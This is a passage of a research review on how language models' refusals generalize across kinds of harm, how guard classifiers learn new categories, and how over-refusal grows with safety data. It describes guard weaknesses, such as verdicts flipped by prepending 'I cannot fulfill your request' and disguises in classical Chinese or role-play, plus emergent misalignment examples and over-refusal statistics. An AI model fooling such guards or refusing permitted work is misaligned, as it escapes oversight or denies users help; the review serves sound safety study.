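Orgad and colleagues point out that removing weights can show that those weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Malware and hate speech could still depend on many other weights that they don't share. The shared weights also don't form a single bottleneck. Disabling refusal in a chatbot required changing only five to seven consecutive layers, but to match the full effect on harmful answers, the researchers had to remove weights across half of Llama's layers, and even half was not enough in the two Qwen models.

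The ability to recognize harm is also largely separate from the ability to produce it. After losing the weights, Llama still identified virtually all harmful requests and could explain what was wrong with them nearly as well as before, though it also labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Training on just 30 harmful examples partly restored its harmful answers, so the model had kept much of the underlying knowledge.

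### What safety training changes

The three chatbots in the matrix had all been through safety training, so the matrix doesn't show whether a pretrained model also has a shared mechanism for harmful answers. In a related test, Orgad and colleagues measured how cleanly harmful output can be separated from other abilities at different stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful output they achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

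| Model | Stage of training | Reduction when the attacker supplies the start of the answer | Reduction when refusals are disabled as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | pretrained | 57.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | safety-trained | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | pretrained | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral 7B | trained to follow instructions, without explicit safety training | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | pretrained | 97.2% | – |
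| Qwen2.5 14B | safety-trained | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | pretrained | 47.1% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | fine-tuned on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | then trained with DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Llama and OLMo fit the researchers' claim that safety training separates harmful output from other abilities. Qwen doesn't on this measure, since its pretrained version did as well as its safety-trained one. But pretrained Qwen already responded to 48% of the harmful requests with a refusal or an added warning, which suggests that its pretraining data included examples of refusal.

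The last column matters because removing weights can simply make a model refuse more. Refusals seem to explain most of the reduction in the OLMo model fine-tuned on example answers, where it shrank from 82.4% to 38.5% once refusals were disabled. After DPO, which trains a model to prefer good answers over bad ones, nearly all of the reduction remained. Orgad and colleagues caution that the cause may be something other than DPO, such as the additional training.

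Transfer between kinds of harm in a safety-trained chatbot is weak evidence that a pretrained model would show the same transfer, because the thousands of examples in the chatbot's earlier training may have created part of the shared structure.

### Teaching refusal one category at a time

Removing a model's ability to produce harmful answers is different from teaching it to refuse. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) strengthened refusals separately in five categories: crime, hate, sexual content, unqualified medical advice, and unqualified legal advice.

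For each category, they first looked for the parts of the chatbot that most affected whether it continued as if refusing or as if complying. They then fine-tuned two copies on harmful requests from that category, changing only those parts. One copy learned to refuse and the other to comply. The final model adds the difference between them to the original:

new weights = original weights + α × (refusing copy − complying copy)

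The setting α controls the strength of the change, which affects less than 5% of the weights.

The table shows how often Gemma 3 4B, a small chatbot from Google, refuses the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a separate dataset. Each of the last five columns gives results for a version of the chatbot trained on one category.

| Requests tested | Original | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
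| Crime | 63.9% | 92.8% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Hate and related | 65.0% | 92.5% | 83.8% | 91.2% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Health advice | 10.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Legal advice and related | 30.0% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Sexual and related | 70.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |

Every version refused more requests in every category, and training on a different category often raised refusals more than training on the matching one. The version trained on crime refused 95% of requests for legal advice, while the one trained on legal advice refused 75%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest refusal rate on an untrained category was 80%, up from 50%, for health advice after training on hate.

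The chatbots still answered most harmless prompts. On a separate set of these, the Gemma versions refused between 1.2% and 11.2%, compared with 0.4% for the original model.

These figures are rough. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in 44 categories, so the health row probably comes from only ten prompts. The hate, legal and sexual rows also include neighbouring categories, so the boundaries between them are less strict than in the experiments that removed weights. The original chatbots already refused many of these requests, so the training may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse.

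Kasliwal and colleagues also compared the parts of Llama they had selected for each category. For each pair of categories, they divided the number of parts in both selections by the number in either one. The average was 0.571, which means that about 73% of the parts selected for one category were also selected for another. Two random selections would give about 0.11, because each selection was a fifth of the eligible parts.

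Some of this overlap may be unrelated to harm, because the method identifies parts that distinguish the start of a refusal from the start of a compliant answer, and those opening words can be similar in every category. The choice of parts also mattered less than the overlap might suggest. Changing the lowest-scoring parts still raised Llama's refusal rate for criminal requests from 42.2% to 65.0%, while changing the highest-scoring parts raised it to 83.6%.

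### A shared way of refusing

Chatbots also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as a question about a person who doesn't exist. Comparing these refusals with safety refusals can help separate a model's representation of harm from its representation of declining.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, the model should decline one prompt because it lacks the knowledge to answer and another because answering would be unsafe. The other two are near copies that it should answer. For example, a request for a made-up person's phone number calls for a knowledge refusal, and a request for a real person's private number calls for a safety refusal.

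Just before the model answered, the researchers recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer. They subtracted the activity for each answerable prompt from the activity for its matching refusal, then averaged the differences to get a *refusal direction* for each of the two types of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. If each direction has a length of 1, their shared component has a length of at least 0.92.

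Much of what a model represents when it refuses a dangerous request is also present when it admits that it doesn't know something, which makes the refusal rates in the last table harder to interpret. Training on crime may increase refusals of sexual requests because the model groups the two together as harmful, or because it uses the same process to decline both. The experiments that removed weights are better evidence for a shared mechanism for harm, because an effect remained after the researchers disabled refusals.

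The two types of refusal aren't interchangeable, however. Son and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to distinguish refusals from answerable prompts using the model's internal activity. They trained each probe on one type of refusal and tested it on both. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Probe trained on | Tested on safety refusals | Tested on knowledge refusals |
|---|---|---|
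| Safety refusals | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Knowledge refusals | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.95 to 0.96 |

The safety probes did about as well on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but the knowledge probes did little better than chance on safety refusals. A probe trained on made-up people and documents may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would not help it identify a dangerous request about a real person. The knowledge refusals may also be easier to identify, since in four of the six models the safety probe was slightly more accurate on them than on the safety refusals it was trained for.

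A probe that almost perfectly separates examples of the kinds of harm it was trained on can still transfer badly to other kinds. A filter's high accuracy on the harms in its training set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle others.

### The same harm in a different form

Some chatbots can point to things in a picture as well as describe it. Such a model might refuse to say which object on a table could hurt somebody, but still draw a box around that object when asked. A robot could then act on the box without anyone having read an answer.

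Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, wrote 15,401 harmful requests both as questions and as instructions to locate something, keeping the picture and the intent the same. For requests involving direct harm, five models refused an average of 62.9% of the questions but only 19.4% of the instructions to locate something.

They then fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on several sets of refusals. These covered direct harm and social bias, such as requests to pick out the criminal in a photograph of ordinary people. A third domain, physical danger around robots, never appeared in training. The table shows how often each version refused harmful requests to locate something.

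| Refusals used in training | Direct harm | Social bias | Danger around robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| 120, covering both domains and both forms | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| 70, on direct harm only | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| 50, on social bias only | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |
| 100, as locating requests only | 94.2% | 91.7% | 71.3% |
| 20, as questions only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

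Refusals clearly carried over between direct harm and bias, though not completely. After training on direct harm alone, the model refused 73.4% of the biased locating requests, up from 15.0%, and only 3.3% of the harmless comparison requests. Training on bias carried over well to direct harm but much less to robots. The model trained on direct harm alone did better on robots than the one trained on both direct harm and bias, so adding a second kind of harm doesn't always help with a third.

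Avoidance transferred much less well when the form of the request changed. Training on the 20 refusals written as questions raised the share of dangerous robot questions the model refused from 45.7% to 63.4%, but the model then refused locating requests less often than the original model did in all three domains. By contrast, training only on refused locating requests also increased refusals of questions in all three.

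The refusals may not have caused the drop below the original model. The training data also included 1,548 ordinary requests to locate objects, all answered helpfully, to preserve the model's ability to locate them. In the version trained to refuse only questions, every locating request in the data was answered, which is consistent with the rule "if asked to locate something, always do it". Training a version on the ordinary requests alone would show how much of the drop they caused.

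A model that fails this way may still recognize the harm. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning favored refusal for 64.5% of the biased locating requests, but the model still marked a target for more than 99% of them.

Shayegani and colleagues used ordinary text prompts to compute a refusal direction in the model's internal activity, then scored each request along it, with 0 for the average harmless prompt and 1 for the average harmful one. VisionReasoner's harmful locating requests averaged 0.08 before training on a mixture that included refused locating requests, and 0.49 afterward. Harmless ones moved only from 0.04 to 0.11. The training seems to have connected a new form of request to a way of refusing that the model already had.

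Bianchi and colleagues trained much older chatbots to refuse harmful questions, and those refusals also transferred poorly to instructions. In both cases, a developer who collected examples of many harms but wrote them all in one form would have left a large gap in what the model refuses. With the account-access filter, an AI agent that has learned to refuse to explain how to get into a former partner's email may still click the reset button.

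### When bad behaviour spreads

Training can also spread unwanted behaviour. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code.

The training examples are ambiguous in the same way as the three requests about a former partner's password. Thousands of examples of bad medical advice fit both the rule "give bad medical advice" and the rule "give advice that harms people". If the model already has something like the second category, nothing in the examples discourages it from using that category.

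Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on 5,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject (medicine, extreme sports or money) and then asked them open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and unrelated to the training subject. The last condition matters because a model trained on risky financial advice will give more of it when someone asks how to make money fast.

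One model trained on bad medical advice suggested that a user fed up with her husband should steal from him to gain leverage. Another, trained on risky financial advice, recommended street racing to a bored user.

To test whether this spread depends on particular weights, the researchers scored each weight's contribution to the bad advice, using the same kind of score as before. They removed the highest-scoring weights from the original chatbot before fine-tuning it on the bad advice. Emergent misalignment fell in every model and for every kind of advice. Removing weights identified from one kind of advice often reduced the spread from another kind too, while removing random weights did not help.

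The chatbots without these weights learned to give the bad advice they were trained on just as well as before. The weights therefore seem to matter for the spread to other subjects, but not for learning the narrow behaviour.

The evidence suggests that these are not the same weights that chatbots need to answer harmful requests. Removing the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Helping a user do harm and giving harmful advice to a user who asked for nothing harmful appear to be largely separate categories inside these models, even though most people would call both harmful. A developer who teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests therefore can't assume that it will also avoid giving dangerous advice.

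## Can a harmful-content classifier learn a new category from a few cases?

If a chatbot's refusals may not generalize to a new kind of harm, its developer can add a guard model that screens requests before they reach the chatbot. The guard only classifies requests, so updating it doesn't change how the chatbot writes. But the developer still has to use a few known cases to build a filter that catches unseen ones.

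### From a few cases to a filter

Suppose the only known cases are the three requests about guessing a former partner's email password. The developer could use them in several ways:

- Fine-tune the guard model on them.
- Convert each request into an embedding and fit a simple formula that separates forbidden embeddings from permitted ones.
- Put the examples in the guard's prompt, next to the request it has to judge, and do no training.
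- Have a language model write text patterns, such as "any request with 'ex' or 'former partner' followed by 'password'", and block whatever matches.
- Give the guard a written policy, such as "block requests to get into someone else's account without their consent".

The text pattern is fast and easy to inspect, but it will never match the SIM-card request. The written policy covers that request if the guard applies the policy correctly.

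In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues compared the first four methods. They also tried a fifth that doesn't use the guard. In this method, a language model writes a short reminder about ethical principles, and the system adds it to the user's request before the chatbot answers.

### One observed attack per family

Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to screen inputs to the chatbots GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used six families of jailbreak, and the harmful requests differed between training, testing on the same families, and testing on altered variants of those families.

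A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, generated the 1,000 imitation attacks per family by summarizing the strategy of an observed attack and applying it to different harmful requests. All five methods used these imitations along with ordinary harmless queries. The fine-tuned guard trained on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless queries. Peng and colleagues then reset its threshold to keep the system's refusal rate unchanged, so the guard couldn't improve just by blocking more queries.

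With one observed attack per family, fine-tuning gave the reductions mentioned earlier, more than 240-fold on the same families and more than 15-fold on altered variants. Text patterns also achieved more than a 15-fold reduction on the same families, but they did much worse on the variants because an altered attack can change the wording that a pattern matches. The embedding classifier also did much worse on the variants. The guard did better on them, both when fine-tuned and when its prompt included the five most similar known attacks. Adding those attacks to the prompt sometimes worked better on the variants than on the original attacks.

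Every method made the system refuse more harmless queries, and fine-tuning had the smallest effect. The test may understate that effect, because the harmless queries for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may partly have learned to recognize WildChat messages. WildChat also contains few harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so a guard that blocked everything in that style would have refused few harmless queries in this test.

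The attacks were requests for familiar kinds of harmful content. The experiment therefore shows that a guard can learn to recognize a new disguise from one case, but it doesn't test whether a guard can learn to recognize a new kind of harm.

Peng and colleagues warn that waiting for an attack to succeed may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

### What the generated variants add

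Peng and colleagues also varied the number of imitations from none to 1,000 per family, still with one observed attack for each family. They repeated the available examples until every training set was the same size, so that only the variety changed. Across the same families and the altered variants together, the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard fell from 12% with no imitations to about 1.3% with 1,000. The rates for text patterns and the embedding classifier roughly halved. The reminder beat both fine-tuning and text patterns when there were no imitations, but adding imitations hardly improved it.

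Many rules fit a single attack, and the imitations eliminate some of them. For example, an imitation that keeps the strategy but changes the subject eliminates rules based on the original subject.

The same applies to the account-access filter. A generator could start from one request about a former partner's email password, keep the goal of unauthorized access, and use what it knows about people, accounts and methods to vary the rest. It might write about a stranger's bank account or a manager's phone. But if the developer told it to keep the method as well, all 1,000 variants would be about guessing passwords, and the filter would be no better prepared for the SIM-card request.

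Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion weights) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though some increases in generator capability raised it. The other methods gained little from a stronger generator.

Some imitations were harmless. When asked for an attack about building a weapon, the generator once wrote a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Adding such a request to the training set as an attack mislabels a permitted request.

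### New kinds of harm in live traffic

A classifier may catch some new kinds of harm without any examples of them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small classifier could flag prompts on risk topics missing from its training data. These prompts came from the same dataset as the training set, so a shared style may have helped.

Other guards have large gaps, which researchers often measure with *F1*, a score that combines coverage with *precision*, the share of blocked items that really are forbidden:

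F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If a guard blocks 60 of 100 forbidden items and 20 permitted ones, its precision is 75%, its coverage is 60% and its F1 is about 67%. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the F1 of existing guards varied widely between categories of harm, with a standard deviation generally above 10 points.

The best evidence on filling such gaps comes from a guard in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a 1.7-billion-weight guard. When staff confirm that a new threat is getting through, they write a description of it and collect at least 30 examples. Three language models then generate about 4,000 training items, half harmful and half harmless. After automatic checks, the system keeps every item that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with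 low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. It trains a new guard on these items and the data from all earlier rounds.

The table shows the F1 score on six threats, in the order Sangfor added them. Three are new kinds of content, and the other three are new ways to disguise familiar harms.

| New threat | Original guard | Just before its round | Just after its round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise: classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
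| Content: misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Content: misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Content: help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Disguise: role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Disguise: mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The guard learned every threat well once it had examples, but learning one kind of content did little to help it detect the next. Training on misinformation about sovereignty barely changed the score for physically harmful misinformation, which went from 71.3 to 70.0. Chatbots showed much more transfer: after learning to refuse one category of harm, they refused others too. The guard may have shown less because misinformation about sovereignty is forbidden by a particular policy and has little in common with what most guards treat as harmful. None of the eight guards from other developers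 scored above 27.1 on sovereignty misinformation.

Generated harmless items were as important as harmful ones. For new content, every harmless item was a near miss on the same topic, such as a request for material that discourages gambling. Ming and colleagues argue that unrelated harmless items would have let the guard classify by topic alone. On the gambling test, coverage rose from 42.6% to 98.9% while over-blocking fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. Training on only the items that were difficult for the old guard gave 89.9% coverage and 8.8% over-blocking, so the easier items were useful too.

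On role-play, by contrast, the original guard blocked too much. It caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. Training cut the share of harmless requests it blocked to 1.7% and barely changed the share of harmful requests it caught. Adding only forbidden examples would not have fixed this, because the guard needed to learn that role-play can be harmless.

Sangfor's figure of 30 is a working rule, since Ming and colleagues did not test smaller numbers. They also did not separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the written description. Most of the test items probably resembled the examples, because they came from the same live traffic. But for the three disguises, the final guard also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks reproduced from other researchers' papers.

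Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats with staff only confirming the threat and preparing the examples. Each of the six rounds in the table took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The one failure was an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly, so they couldn't generate enough variety to make up for having only thirty real cases.

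Someone or something also has to notice a new category before a classifier can learn it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when an input looks unusual. It was developed after tests in which Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of attacks of an unfamiliar type. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, AdaptiveGuard adapted to all three disguises and to gambling. But it never detected either kind of misinformation, which reads like ordinary text, as unusual, and its F1 on misinformation about sovereignty was 18.8.

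### When a guard learns the wrong feature

A guard model that judges a chatbot's answers can learn the wrong rule even from thousands of training examples if one kind of example is missing or rare. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in two datasets used to train such guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful".

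The gap comes from how developers usually build these datasets. They get harmless answers from safety-trained chatbots, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from chatbots without that training. Hardly any answer contains both a refusal and harmful content, so a guard that treats every refusal as proof of safety will correctly classify nearly all the training examples that contain one.

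To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the beginning of 282 harmful answers and left the harmful text unchanged. The table gives the share of answers for which at least one of three refusal sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless, and the same figure for three sentences that weren't refusals.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
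|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's verdicts depended on the meaning of the refusal, not just on a keyword. Adding "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, adding the full sentence changed 21.4%, and adding "fulfill your request" alone changed none.

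Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe answers of more varied kinds, including answers that explain a danger or offer a safer alternative. A guard trained on these can't identify every safe answer by looking for a refusal. But the guards in the table differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training the same guard with and without harmful answers that contain refusals would be a better test.

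Feng and colleagues instead switched off a small number of components inside seven guards, without retraining them. This cut the average share of verdicts that a refusal could change from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognized harmful answers and genuine refusals about as well as before.

Generated variants can have a similar gap. If a generator never writes a harmful answer that begins with an apology, 10,000 more answers from it won't teach the guard about that case. The developer has to think of the combination and ask for it.

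### Training on a written rule

A developer can also generate training data from a written description, without any observed cases. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of permitted and restricted content, which they call a constitution. They used a language model to generate examples of everything on the lists, then translated the examples, reworded them and disguised them with known jailbreaks.

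They tested this on chemical weapons, using classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods not included in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the guard, with either instructions alone or 32 examples in its prompt, gave less protection, more refusals and higher costs. Adding more examples to the prompt generally helped, but each one makes every later check more expensive.

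The list of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40%, even though permitted examples contain no attacks. A developer has to set the blocking threshold high enough to let harmless requests through. If harmless chemistry questions get high scores, the threshold must be higher, and more attacks score below it. Training on permitted examples lowers the scores of harmless questions, so the developer can lower the threshold and block more attacks.

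Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers by starting from a pretrained model than from one already trained to be harmless. They suggest that a safety-trained model may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while their constitution restricted only chemical weapons. If a model has already learned a category that is similar to the one the developer wants but not the same, training may have to undo part of what it learned.

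*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the method to harm in general. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The smaller of its two guards, with 0.8 billion weights, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public tests, higher than any other open guard tested, including some with up to 27 billion weights. It wrongly blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Training took about 1.26 million records, so writing rules reduces the number of cases that people must find but not the number needed to train the guard.

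Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), combines a guard with *linear probes*, much simpler classifiers trained on the chatbot's internal activity. On existing jailbreaks, the probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned guards and needed almost no extra compute. One probe screens all traffic, and a probe and a guard together check whatever the first probe flags. The whole system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version with a single large guard. The embedding classifier in *Rapid Response* is just as simple, but it relied on a small, separate embedding model. A classifier this simple can do much better with a large chatbot's internal activity and plenty of training data.

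### Reading the rule at run time

The remaining option is to give the guard the policy every time it judges a request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input and reason about whether the content breaks it. A developer can then add a new category by editing the policy, an approach OpenAI recommends when a harm is new or examples are scarce.

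This only works if the policy is precise. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment more than 300 lines long. Each rule resolves some borderline case that the other rules would leave open. Writing such a policy therefore requires many of the same near misses that training a classifier would, though each has to be settled only once.

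Models also make mistakes when they apply long policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models conversations and policies with about 20 rules each, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This is a strict standard, since a model that was right about each of 20 rules 97% of the time would get the whole set right only about 54% of the time if its errors were independent.

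Exceptions and conditions, such as the exception for the owner's consent in the account-access rule, lowered the score to 35.3%. When the researchers rewrote the policies using invented concepts, the score fell to 12.9%. The models apparently relied on familiar ideas of harm and had trouble applying a policy from its text alone.

A model can also give the right verdict without using the relevant rule. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a policy, deleted only the broken rules from the policy, and checked whether the model's verdict changed to safe. The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first. It changed in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply written policies.

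Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) had reported in *DynaGuard* that their guard was competitive with leading reasoning models on user-written policies. The two results are compatible, because a guard that already classifies some content as harmful will often be right under any policy that forbids it. In Li, Zhao and Xiao's test, changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The guard did use the policy in some way, since it labeled almost everything safe when given no policy. But the guard may still block content that a developer permits if most policies forbid it.

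Image guards have similar trouble. *SafeVision* (2025) tested models on eight categories missing from its own guard's training set, giving each model a written policy and four text examples. General-purpose models and the new guard did well, but two older specialized guards did poorly. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a guard fine-tuned on one extreme policy labeled every image safe under the other policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this failure by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

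Labelled examples are still useful even when a model can read the policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model gave correct verdicts under every policy at once for 46.3% of items, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to find the relevant content and a reasoning model to judge it. The reasoning model therefore can't catch a new kind of harm that the small classifiers miss.

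## What keeps avoidance from spreading to harmless requests?

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse three requests about guessing a former partner's email password. A woman locked out of her own email then asks how to get back in, and the chatbot refuses because her request shares most of its wording with those three. More forbidden examples won't fix this, because "refuse everything" fits any number of them, and each new one that mentions a password strengthens the link between that word and refusal.

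*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones they were trained to refuse. The researchers removed the harmful part from harmful training requests, which left harmless versions such as a request for how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". Models trained to refuse the originals often refused the harmless versions too, but did so less often as the researchers reworded them to look less like the originals.

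### Tests made of permitted near misses

Ordinary test questions rarely reveal this error. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences on a model. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions, but its refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose by 8 percentage points with one and 16 with the other.

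Leading models now refuse almost nothing in XSTest, so researchers have built harder tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six commercial models on several of them in August 2026. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused. The first three tests contain prompts their makers labelled harmless, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

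| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, stopped by a separate filter | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% | 34.6% |

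On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter outside the model caused nearly three-quarters of the refusals an Opus 5 user would see (last row). Retraining the model wouldn't change those refusals.

In the first four rows, the models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. But in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found no such pattern in a larger comparison of 21 models with downloadable weights. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts, and this rate had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata did badly on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%.

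These results are compatible. The 21 models differ widely in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which probably hides the trade-off each developer faces when deciding how cautious to make a particular model.

Over-refusal also varies with the subject and the people mentioned. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama 3 8B declined to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless research prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7% of the time. There were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a near-zero score on XSTest doesn't rule out a very high refusal rate in one field.

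### What happens as safety data grow

Pham and colleagues found in October 2025 that adding refusals to a training set brings diminishing safety gains while the model refuses more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Bianchi and colleagues had found the same two years earlier.

Some of the training examples were wrong. The pool that both groups used includes a harmless request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies, and the response lectures the user that robbery is illegal. Training on that example teaches over-refusal. But Pham and colleagues also saw over-refusal rise when they used only refusals of harmful requests, so mislabelled examples can't be the whole explanation.

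### Explanations without apologies

Kim and Kim found that the wording of the refusals is a large part of the explanation. A typical training answer contains a *refusal statement*, which is a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a *rationale*, which explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained pretrained models on the same harmful requests with three kinds of answer: the statement alone, the rationale alone, or the statement followed by the rationale.

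After training on both parts, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a house or how to blow up a balloon. After training on rationales alone, it warned that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous, but gave steps for inflating the balloon.

Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. The table gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused.

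| Model | Training answers | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement only | 52% | 68% | 76% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and rationale | 61% | 63% | 64% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rationale only | 29% | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement only | 44% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and rationale | 51% | 52% | 53% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | Rationale only | 25% | 29% | 29% | 32% |

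Training on rationales alone caused the fewest false refusals at every dataset size, both in Llama and in the two other models tested at these sizes, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Adding safety data increased false refusals most when the answers were stock refusals. With rationales alone, Llama's rate hardly changed between the smallest dataset and the largest, but Gemma's rose by 8 percentage points and Qwen's by 11. Using a bigger model didn't help much. With 256 examples, Llama 3.1 70B refused 62% of the harmless prompts after training on statements and 25% after training on rationales.

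All these rates are high partly because the judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. By the same standard, Meta's chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 15%, so training on rationales alone falls well short of a full commercial training process.

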